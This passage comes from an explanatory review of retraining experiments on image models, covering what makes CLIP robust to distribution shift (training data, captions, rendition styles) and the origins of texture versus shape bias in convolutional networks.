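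They trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, both with a ResNet-50 image network. In a variant of the CLIP model, they replaced the untrained text network with the trained one from OpenAI's CLIP and kept it frozen. The table gives accuracies in percent. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and settings.

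| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, OpenAI text network | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 60% of images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

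When trained on all the images, the label models were more accurate than the caption models on every test set, but a fair comparison of robustness needs models with similar ImageNet scores, such as the caption model at 31.5% and the label model at 29.3%. These two were almost level on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. The label model did slightly better on sketches and the caption model did clearly better on ObjectNet, so the two kinds of model follow the same trend only roughly. Neither kind was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

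Half a million captions may be too few to learn much language from. Using OpenAI's text network, which was trained on 400 million captions, addresses this concern. It raised accuracy on every test but left the models near the same trend.

The caption models trained for 32 passes through the data and the classifiers for 90, with different optimisers. The results of Miller and colleagues suggest that such differences mostly move models along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, so the differences are unlikely to have hidden a large effect of captions on robustness.

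### Robust training without a language model

If captions don't make CLIP robust, a model trained on varied images without a language network should also be robust. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, which contains about 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on YFCC show effective robustness, although they are much less accurate than OpenAI's because they were trained on less data.

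The researchers trained the replacement for CLIP in two stages. They started with a network trained on the YFCC images, without their captions, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that pulls together the vectors of two distorted copies of the same photograph. They then searched each caption for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as labels. They kept only the images whose captions named exactly one class, which left 1.7 million images, or 11% of the set, and fine-tuned the network to predict these labels.

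This model got 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP, with the same architecture and all the captions, got 37.9% and 19.9%. The label model trained on 60% of ImageNet-Captions scored higher on ImageNet, at 41.2%, but averaged only 17.0% over the four shifted sets in the table. Changing the images therefore made more difference than removing the language network.

Captions still supplied the labels in this experiment, but simple word matching was enough. This fits the conclusion of Fang and colleagues that captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied web images that nobody has labelled by hand.

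### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Zero-shot classification also depends on the text that the user writes for each class. Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred variations of this text on one trained CLIP model, changing the sentence templates, adding random words and swapping class names for synonyms. Some variations increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, much as mixing in random guesses would. For example, if a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 63% on the shifted set guessed at random half the time, it would get about 37.5% and 31.5%. Its drop would shrink from 12 points to 6 without any improvement in what it had learned.

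To test whether the contrastive loss explains CLIP's robustness, they evaluated models trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn by comparing images with each other. These models had little or no effective robustness, so a contrastive loss is not enough by itself. The experiments do not quite show that it is unnecessary, because the YFCC model without a language network had also started from contrastive training. A classifier they trained from scratch on the YFCC labels reached only 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison. A contrastive loss might still help a network benefit from varied data.

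Masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, had more effective robustness than the contrastive models when trained on ImageNet, though still far less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues call the reason an open question.

### What "diverse data" leaves open

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of training images matters more for CLIP's robustness than captions or prompts do, but they don't show which properties of the images matter. Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to a more diverse distribution, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity by itself. YFCC and ImageNet differ in their subjects, compositions, image styles and method of selection. The source website can't fully explain the difference, since much of ImageNet came from Flickr, as YFCC did. The number of classes is also an unlikely explanation, because cutting ImageNet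 to 125 classes had no effect. Drawings and paintings are another possible explanation, which later experiments tested by removing them from the training data.

Effective robustness measures a model's behaviour rather than its representations, and a zero-shot answer depends on the text vectors as well as the image representation. The CLIP and SimCLR models trained on YFCC could have similar robustness while arranging images quite differently, just as two CIFAR-10 networks in the experiments of Nielsen and colleagues had nearly equal losses but different representations. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) looks inside the network for a link between robustness and polysemanticity, the tendency of one unit to respond to several unrelated concepts.

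### Which test set counts as standard

The most serious qualification is that effective robustness depends on which test is used as the standard. The usual choice is ImageNet, which suits models trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) built a second standard test from held-out YFCC images. Models trained on YFCC mostly looked more robust than ImageNet models when they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, but the ranking reversed when they predicted it from YFCC accuracy.

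The reason is that a model tends to do poorly on a standard test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts a low score on the shifted test, and the model easily beats it. To remove this advantage, Shi, Carlini and colleagues predicted the shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

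where $x$ and $y$ are the two standard accuracies. The line becomes a plane, and most models lie close to it. They tried the same method on small images, with models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet or on both. On CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points when CIFAR-10 was the only standard test, and 0.56 points with both. The gains of CLIP-like models also diminished under the new measure.

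This weakens the claim that web data is more robust in general. It doesn't weaken the claim that data matters more than captions, because the caption and label models were trained on the same ImageNet-Captions images. The raw accuracies also don't change. CLIP still loses fewer points on ImageNetV2, but part of its advantage over the baseline comes from training on something other than ImageNet.

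### Later comparisons of captions and labels

Later controlled experiments disagree about whether the training objective affects robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) compares models trained on captions with ordinary classifiers, controlling for the quantity and diversity of data. Among high-accuracy models, those trained on captions were less robust. The paper measures robustness by average accuracy on shifted test sets, without using a fitted line, so its result does not depend on the choice of baseline.

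*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) reports the opposite for CC3M, a set of captioned web images, where CLIP training gave better robustness than label training with several image architectures. In a related experiment, every method trained a small network on vectors from an already trained CLIP model. That design tests what an objective adds to an existing representation and has less bearing on how the representation arose. Still, the CC3M result suggests that captions may affect robustness on some datasets.

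Captions can also help make models robust to class imbalance. Web data contains many images of some classes and very few of others, and a classifier may learn to favour the common ones. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) finds that more descriptive captions make CLIP's predictions less dependent on class frequency. Training an ordinary classifier on only a sample of the classes at a time reproduces much of CLIP's advantage here.

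### Robustness factor by factor

A single robustness score can hide opposite effects, so Tu and colleagues measured effective robustness separately for different image features. They used ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet test set labelled for features such as pose, background and texture, and tested ten of these features. CLIP models did better than other models on six, including shape, texture and colour, but worse on pose and on partly visible objects.

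Robustness also differed by training source. At the same overall accuracy, models trained on LAION did better on images with unusual shapes, while models trained on OpenAI's own dataset did better on background and pose. No source was best on everything, so ranking datasets by robustness makes little sense without naming the kind of change. But the comparison used existing models, and only OpenAI could train on its private dataset, so other choices by OpenAI could explain part of the difference.

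Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found clearer effects of architecture and training objective in a larger follow-up, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They tested CLIP models on image corruptions that take account of depth, such as fog that thickens with distance, using only models trained on LAION to keep the data source constant. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on the corrupted images rose faster for convolutional networks than for transformers, and the difference grew with the severity of the corruption.

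They also fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on the same ImageNet images with different losses, then measured shape bias. This test uses images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, and shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either. In one model it fell from 0.575 to 0.401 with the usual classification loss, but only to 0.561 with a contrastive loss that kept images matched to text. Since the images were the same, the difference came from the training method. The second model showed the same pattern.

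## Retraining experiments that remove an image style from CLIP's data

Fang and colleagues left open which property of the training images makes CLIP robust, and one candidate is image style. LAION contains drawings, paintings and graphics as well as photographs, while ImageNet contains almost only photographs. CLIP models trained on LAION far outperform ImageNet classifiers on the sketches and artwork in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Training on varied images may have led the models to learn general features, such as the outline of a dog in any medium. Or they may do well on sketches because they trained on many of them.

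### Removing the images closest to the tests

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first found that about 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, the 400-million-image version of LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that more closely resembled a training image. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their vectors in an already trained CLIP model. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% of those with a similarity close to 1. This correlation is only weak evidence that similarity itself raises accuracy, because a clear, typical sketch may be easy to classify and also have many lookalikes on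 the web.

They therefore removed the lookalikes and trained again. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a lion had a similarity of 0.6, they would delete every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. The remaining LAION images are no closer to the test set than ImageNet's images. They applied this to LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images to it.

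Removing the 8.3 million training images that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14%, so the close matches accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point advantage. Removing close matches to six test sets at once cut 12.4 million images, and the model still got 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R (down from 72.9%). Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

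### The sketches that remained

This pruning removes only images that closely resemble particular test images, so most of the style stays in the training set. A sketch of a cat, for example, is kept unless it closely resembles a test image. The researchers acknowledged this in 2023 and wrote that removing a whole style would require a classifier that could recognise it.

In 2024, several researchers from the 2023 study built a classifier to detect image style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) defines a domain as a group of images with a common style, and domain contamination as the presence of a test's style in the training data. Using the classifier, they found that at least 6.4% of the pruned training set from 2023, or about 12 million images, were renditions (drawings, paintings, graphics and similar pictures). By the same strict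 standard, 0.4% of ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 images, are renditions. The 2023 comparison with ImageNet classifiers had therefore matched the training sets on similarity to individual test images, but not on how much they contained of the test's style.

### LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used texture to separate natural images from renditions. They classed images that keep fine texture as natural, including realistic computer renders and watermarked photographs, and images with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They classed mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, as ambiguous. One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by this rule. Two others then relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93%.

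The researchers trained style classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and chose the best one for each style. They set the thresholds high enough that, on a separate set of labelled images, 98% of the images each classifier accepted belonged to its style. At this setting the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions, but LAION-200M is so large that they still selected 57 million natural images, which became LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, which became LAION-Rendition. The other 64% of LAION-200M went into neither dataset.

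The test sets also needed cleaning. DomainNet contains images of 345 classes in six styles. Its DomainNet-Real part should contain only photographs, but 111 images in a sample of 1,000 were renditions. The researchers used the same classifiers to remove such images from all the test sets.

### Training without renditions

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. In two of the sets, renditions replaced some of the photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the cleaned tests, five with natural images and seven with renditions.

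| Training set (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The architecture, objective and number of images stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference. The original rendition tests would have understated the gain because they contain some photographs, which are easier for the model trained only on natural images. That model got 21.98% on these uncleaned tests.

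Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained only on photographs with models trained on random samples of LAION-200M, at dataset sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the photograph-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other model on most rendition tests, so adding photographs did not close the gap. The researchers expect the same at larger scales, though their largest dataset was still far smaller than the 400 million images that OpenAI used.

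The researchers did not control which objects appear in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, and they expect the two sets to differ in objects as well as style. If renditions on the web show more of the tested objects than photographs do, the replacement could help for that reason too. This is unlikely to account for 23 points, because a large change in the available objects should also have affected accuracy on natural images.

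### Mixing styles and mixing sources

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportion of renditions, keeping the total number of images fixed, to find the mixture that gives the best overall accuracy when natural images and renditions count equally. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the figure that plots these results gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. Only equal parts falls in both ranges. The supply of renditions limits an equal mixture to about 32 million images. A developer who cares more about photographs than sketches would want a different mixture.

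In an earlier study, *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the source of the training images rather than their style. They trained CLIP models on six sources with 5 to 15 million images each: Flickr (through YFCC), Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-image site Shutterstock, and two collections of captioned web images, LAION and CC12M. All six followed the same trend on ImageNetV2 but differed on the other tests, and no source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while models trained on Reddit had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. Each source may help most with the kinds of picture it contains, as stock-image sites sell many illustrations and Reddit users post photographs of things in their homes. But this is a guess, because Nguyen and colleagues did not count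 the styles or settings in the six sources.

A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from each source alone. Training on all 30 million images gave the same trend as the 15-million-image mixture. Changing the proportions of the two sources moved the trend smoothly from one source's to the other's.

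Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a model of two noisy classes much like that of Miller and colleagues, except that the slope of the line now depends on the training data. Let $\theta$ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the corresponding directions in the standard and shifted tests. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise in each test. After the transformation $\Phi^{-1}$, the two accuracies lie on a line through the origin with slope

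$$\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

The number of training images and the noise of the training algorithm affect both accuracies equally, so they cancel out of the slope. If two tests have equal noise and their directions are 60° apart, a source whose direction matches the standard test exactly gives a slope of $\cos 60°/\cos 0° = 0.5$. A source whose direction lies 20° towards the shifted test gives a slope of $\cos 40°/\cos 20° = 0.82$. An equal mixture of the two, with signals of equal strength, lies 10° towards the shifted test and gives a slope of 0.65. For models with 75% accuracy on the standard test, these slopes predict shifted accuracies of about 63%, 71% and 67%. The mixture's accuracy falls between those of its sources because its direction is an average of theirs.

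Real networks behaved similarly. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of a model trained on YFCC and a model trained on LAION, the result fell on the same robustness trend as a single model trained on both sources. Training on the mixture gave no more robustness than averaging two separate models, which is evidence against the idea that training on more sources makes a network learn more general features. However, both sources already contained several styles, so the experiment does not test what happens when a second style is added to data that contained only one.

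### New combinations of style and object

A training set that includes sketches usually includes sketches of the objects the model is tested on. To recognise a sketch of a lion, a model might need other sketches of lions, or it might need only photographs of lions and sketches of other things. Researchers call the second case compositional generalisation, because the model has to combine a style and an object that never appeared together in training.

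Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two possibilities. They started with the ImageNet-Captions images and photographs from DomainNet, then added different combinations of DomainNet's other five styles, which are clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" (very simple doodles). They tested each model only on images of 15 chosen classes, including lion, banana and traffic light, in one style, but the model still had to choose among all 345 class names. For each test style, they used training sets of comparable size. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

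| Training data | Clipart | Infographic | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Every style except the test style | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs, and the test style without the 15 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Every style, but the test style without the 15 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
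| Every style with all classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1% without any sketches from DomainNet. Clipart and paintings contributed most to this transfer, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly reduced accuracy. Accuracy on paintings did not improve with training on the other styles. Even for sketches, accuracy stayed 14 points below that of a model trained on sketches of the tested classes. When Kempf and colleagues added those sketches a few at a time, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number, so a handful was not enough to close the gap.

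More surprisingly, adding sketches of the other 330 classes did not help with sketches of the 15 tested classes. Accuracy was 28.1% with them and 30.1% without any sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that if every sketch in training shows one of the 330 classes, a model can learn that a sketch is always one of those and never a tested class such as lion. They tested this by replacing the sketches with others from ImageNet-Sketch, whose classes were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. The effect of adding a style therefore depends on which objects appear in it. Training on sketches was useful, but in the first version, pairing them with the wrong classes had cancelled the benefit.

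In repeats of the experiments, classifiers trained on labels instead of captions also benefited from training on more styles. When the test style was missing from training, they were more accurate than CLIP in four of the five styles, so transfer to an unseen style doesn't require captions. CLIP was more accurate than the classifiers when training included part of the test style.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation may also explain the pruning result from 2023. Pruning removed the sketches closest to the test images but left sketches of many other things, so the pruned set was much like their most favourable training set. They say that other factors could have contributed. An obvious one is that the pruning probably also left many sketches of the tested classes that didn't closely resemble a test image.

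### Shared features and circuits

Kempf and colleagues then compared how their models represent the same class in different styles. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few of 4,096 features. For each class, they measured how many of the most important features two styles shared. With more styles in the training data, this overlap increased by about 7 percentage points for clipart and about 4 for sketches. The models that generalised better therefore also represented the styles more similarly.

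A model trained on every style reached 50.7% accuracy on doodles of classes it had seen as doodles, but 1.7% on doodles of other classes. The researchers first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style ("a doodle of a lion") and could have led the model to represent doodles separately from other styles. When they retrained with neutral captions such as "an image of a lion", the final vectors for doodles lay much closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on classes the model had not seen as doodles was only 0.7%.

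The researchers found a difference in the earlier layers. They used CKA to compare pairs of styles within one network, measuring how similarly the classes' average vectors were arranged in each style. Doodles were the least similar to the other styles. The researchers also looked for the circuit behind each class, meaning the neurons that contribute most to the model's score for that class and the connections between them. They estimated how much the score would change if they set each neuron to zero, kept the top 10% in each layer, and linked each of these to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the circuits for doodles scored 0.218 against those for other styles, while the other styles averaged 0.268. Two styles can thus have similar final vectors even though the network computes them in partly different ways.

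Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model must share features and circuits across styles to generalise. Their evidence fits this claim but doesn't establish it, because it comes mainly from one unusual style and they did not vary the amount of sharing to see whether accuracy changed. A doodle of a few strokes has little in common with a painting, which could explain both the separate circuits and the low accuracy.

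### General features or coverage of the test styles

CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings comes mostly from having such images in its training data. LAION-Natural has over forty times as many images as ImageNet, yet a model trained on it had effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R much closer to that of ImageNet classifiers. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that were further from ImageNet. This also supports the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than retraining because fine-tuning may damage general features as well as knowledge of particular styles.

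On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the natural-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION-200M, so having renditions in the training data doesn't explain CLIP's robustness on photographs. The model's training photographs may have led to more general features, or they may include the same unusual poses and backgrounds as these tests. Finding out which would require removing such photographs and training again, and a classifier for unusual poses would be harder to build than one for sketches.

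Some ability also carries over from photographs to renditions. The natural-only model scored 17.81% on rendition tests, where guessing would get at most 0.5% because each test has at least 200 classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so photographs must provide some features that are useful for recognizing renditions. But adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs did.

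## Retraining experiments on texture and shape in image classifiers

In an ordinary photograph, an elephant's outline and its wrinkled grey skin appear together, so a classifier can label elephants correctly from either one. Removing a style from the training data does not separate these two cues. To find out which cue networks use, researchers made images in which shape and texture match different labels. They then retrained networks on images where only one of the two predicts the label.

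### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed a standard convolutional neural network (CNN), ResNet-50, a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. It classified the first as "tabby cat" with 71% probability and the second as "Indian elephant" with 81%. They then used a style transfer algorithm to keep the layout of the cat photograph but repaint it with the colours and fine patterns of the elephant skin. People still see a cat in the result, but the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 64%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

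The full test has 1,280 such cue-conflict images in 16 everyday categories, and in 1,200 of them the shape and the texture belong to different categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They also tested the networks on silhouettes and line drawings, where the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never trained on such pictures, so the low scores could reflect the unfamiliar style rather than poor use of shape.

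Suppose a network gives the shape category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 450 and some other category for the remaining 600. Its shape bias is

$$\frac{150}{150+450} = 25\%$$

The score excludes the 600 answers that match neither cue. A second network that gives 30 shape answers, 90 texture answers and 1,080 others also scores 25%, although only 10% of its answers match either cue.

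People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four networks had trained on ImageNet, so the choice of dataset can't explain the 26-point spread among them.

### Making texture uninformative

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that relying on texture helps networks classify ImageNet images. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, in which each ImageNet image keeps its label but takes on the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A photograph of a lemur, for example, might take on the brushwork of a harbour scene. The object's outline mostly survives, but the brushwork has no connection with the label.

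The researchers checked the stylized dataset with a BagNet, a network that can use small patches of an image but not how they fit together. With 9 × 9 pixel patches, it had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10% of stylized ones. Local patterns alone are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, and repainting the images made those patterns much less useful for classification.

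A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, against 22% for the same architecture trained on the original ImageNet images. The labels and the training objective were also the same, so the difference is strong evidence that the images can determine which cue a network uses. The test images were also made by style transfer, which might favour a network trained on stylized images. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different style-transfer algorithm for the training set.

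Training on stylized images also transferred better to photographs than training on photographs did to stylized images. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, while the one trained on ordinary ImageNet reached 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet, the stylized-trained network had a top-one accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet closed this gap, giving 76.7%.

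### Learning shape when the labels require it

Texture might still be easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn, with ImageNet merely allowing them to rely on it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, once with the shape as the label and once with the texture. The three sets of images were the style-transfer images, ImageNet photographs with different kinds of noise or blur as the "texture", and large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of tiny S's.

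The letters give the fairest comparison because the large and small shapes come from the same alphabet and both labels are fully recoverable from the image. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and fewer passes through it to learn the large letter. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the inductive biases of convolutional networks.

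The experiment shows only that the networks can learn shape readily when the labels require it. Inductive bias matters only when several solutions fit the data, so training a network on one cue at a time does not test it. The letters also compare large shapes with small ones more than they compare shape with a texture like fur, because a tiny S is itself a shape.

### Cropping, blur and noise

In the rest of their experiments, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and used the cue-conflict images only as a test. One possible cause of texture bias was random cropping. Standard training uses a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph, enlarged to full size. A small crop from a photograph of an elephant may contain plenty of skin and no outline. When they always cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four architectures they tried,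 for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50.

Cropping, like blurring or adding noise, is a form of data augmentation, in which the training program alters images before the network processes them. It changes the training distribution just as collecting different photographs would, although researchers often list it among the training settings. Hermann and colleagues added one augmentation after another to the training of a ResNet-50. The first two columns give the percentage of test images for which the network's answer matched the shape and the texture, respectively.

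| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + altering 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
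| + training three times as long | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The last two networks answered by shape more often than by texture without training on stylized images. Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score does not come only from the loss of texture answers. Accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by more than five points because texture is useful for classifying those photographs and the networks used it less.

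Augmentation also changes how networks represent unaltered images. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, trained copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of noise, then compared the networks' activations for 10,000 clean test images, ignoring differences in the activations' rotation and overall scale. As the noise increased, the arrangement of the images shifted along a path regular enough for a linear regression to predict the noise level used to train a network left out of the fit. In a related comparison, weak augmentation shifted the representation about as much as a new random initialization did, and strong augmentation shifted it more.

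### Objective and architecture

To find out how much the training objective matters, Hermann and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet without its labels, froze their convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top. One objective was to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Another was SimCLR, the contrastive method from the CLIP experiments. The results for ResNet-50 follow.

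| Objective | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 13.5 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Predicting rotation | 14.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 |
| Predicting labels, with SimCLR's augmentation | 23.1 | 34.0 | 40.4 |

Label training with SimCLR's blur and colour distortion favoured shape even more than SimCLR did, so the augmentation explains SimCLR's apparent preference for shape better than the objective does. Rotation prediction raised shape bias by 10 points, mostly because the network gave fewer texture answers; it gave almost as few shape answers as before. Texture answers may have fallen because fur looks much the same at any rotation and so does not help with the task. In AlexNet, the same objective raised shape bias from 29.8% to 47.0%, and shape answers increased somewhat. Rotation prediction therefore has an effect of its own,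 though neither network reached a majority of shape answers.

In some comparisons, architecture affected shape bias less than one might expect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention between nearby positions lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%, so convolution itself is unlikely to be the cause of the low shape bias. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, no better as a group than ordinary networks.

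Hermann and colleagues describe the effects of architecture and objective as small and call the dataset's statistics the most important factor. Their figures qualify the claim about architecture. With identical random crops, AlexNet scored 28.2% and VGG-16 scored 11.2%, a 17-point gap, while the most effective single augmentation raised ResNet-50's score by only 11 points. The claim about the dataset rests on the combined augmentations, which raised the score by 43 points. The ranking also depends on the range of architectures and augmentations they tried.

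Shape bias describes a network's answers, but its representation can contain cues that those answers don't reflect. Linear probes on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet identified the shape of a conflict image 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks mostly answered by texture, even though their activations contained plenty of information about shape. Some of that information was lost in the layers after the last convolution. Retraining on different images could therefore change a network's shape bias by changing how the final layers weight the cues, while changing the earlier layers' representations less.

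### How a network comes to rely on one cue

These results fit a simple mechanism, in which training strengthens whatever cue predicts the label and is easy to extract. A tiny linear classifier shows how the two conditions combine. It has to separate cats from elephants using two inputs, one for shape and one for texture. Each is positive for a cat and negative for an elephant, but the texture signal is twice as strong, at ±2 against ±1. The score is

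$$s = w_{\text{shape}}\,x_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{texture}}\,x_{\text{texture}}$$

and a positive score means "cat". Both cues are always right in training, so either would be enough. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input. Starting from zero, the texture weight is therefore always twice the shape weight. If the shape weight has reached 1, a cat with elephant skin gets a score of $1(1) + 2(-2) = -3$, and the classifier calls it an elephant.

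When every training image has a random texture, as in Stylized-ImageNet, the texture feature is positive for half of the cats and half of the elephants, so its effects on the texture weight cancel out. Only the shape weight grows, and the classifier now labels the cat with elephant skin as a cat. Small random crops weaken the shape signal by cutting off outlines, and blur and noise weaken the texture signal.

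The labels determine whether shape or texture is the more useful cue. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, tested this by training networks on the same images with different labels. They blended pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as the shape of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and added the blends to ordinary training. One network learned to label this image a chimpanzee and another to label it a lemon. The network trained on shape labels scored 27.9% on sketches and 73.3% on close-ups of materials, while the one trained on texture labels scored 24.3% and 79.2%. A third network, trained to label the image 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon, scored 28.4% and 75.8%, better than standard training on both tests.

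Architecture can also matter under this mechanism, because the strength of a signal depends partly on the network that extracts it. VGG-16 may extract a stronger texture signal than AlexNet from the same photographs, which would explain why the two scored so differently after the same training.

### Do people learn the bias too?

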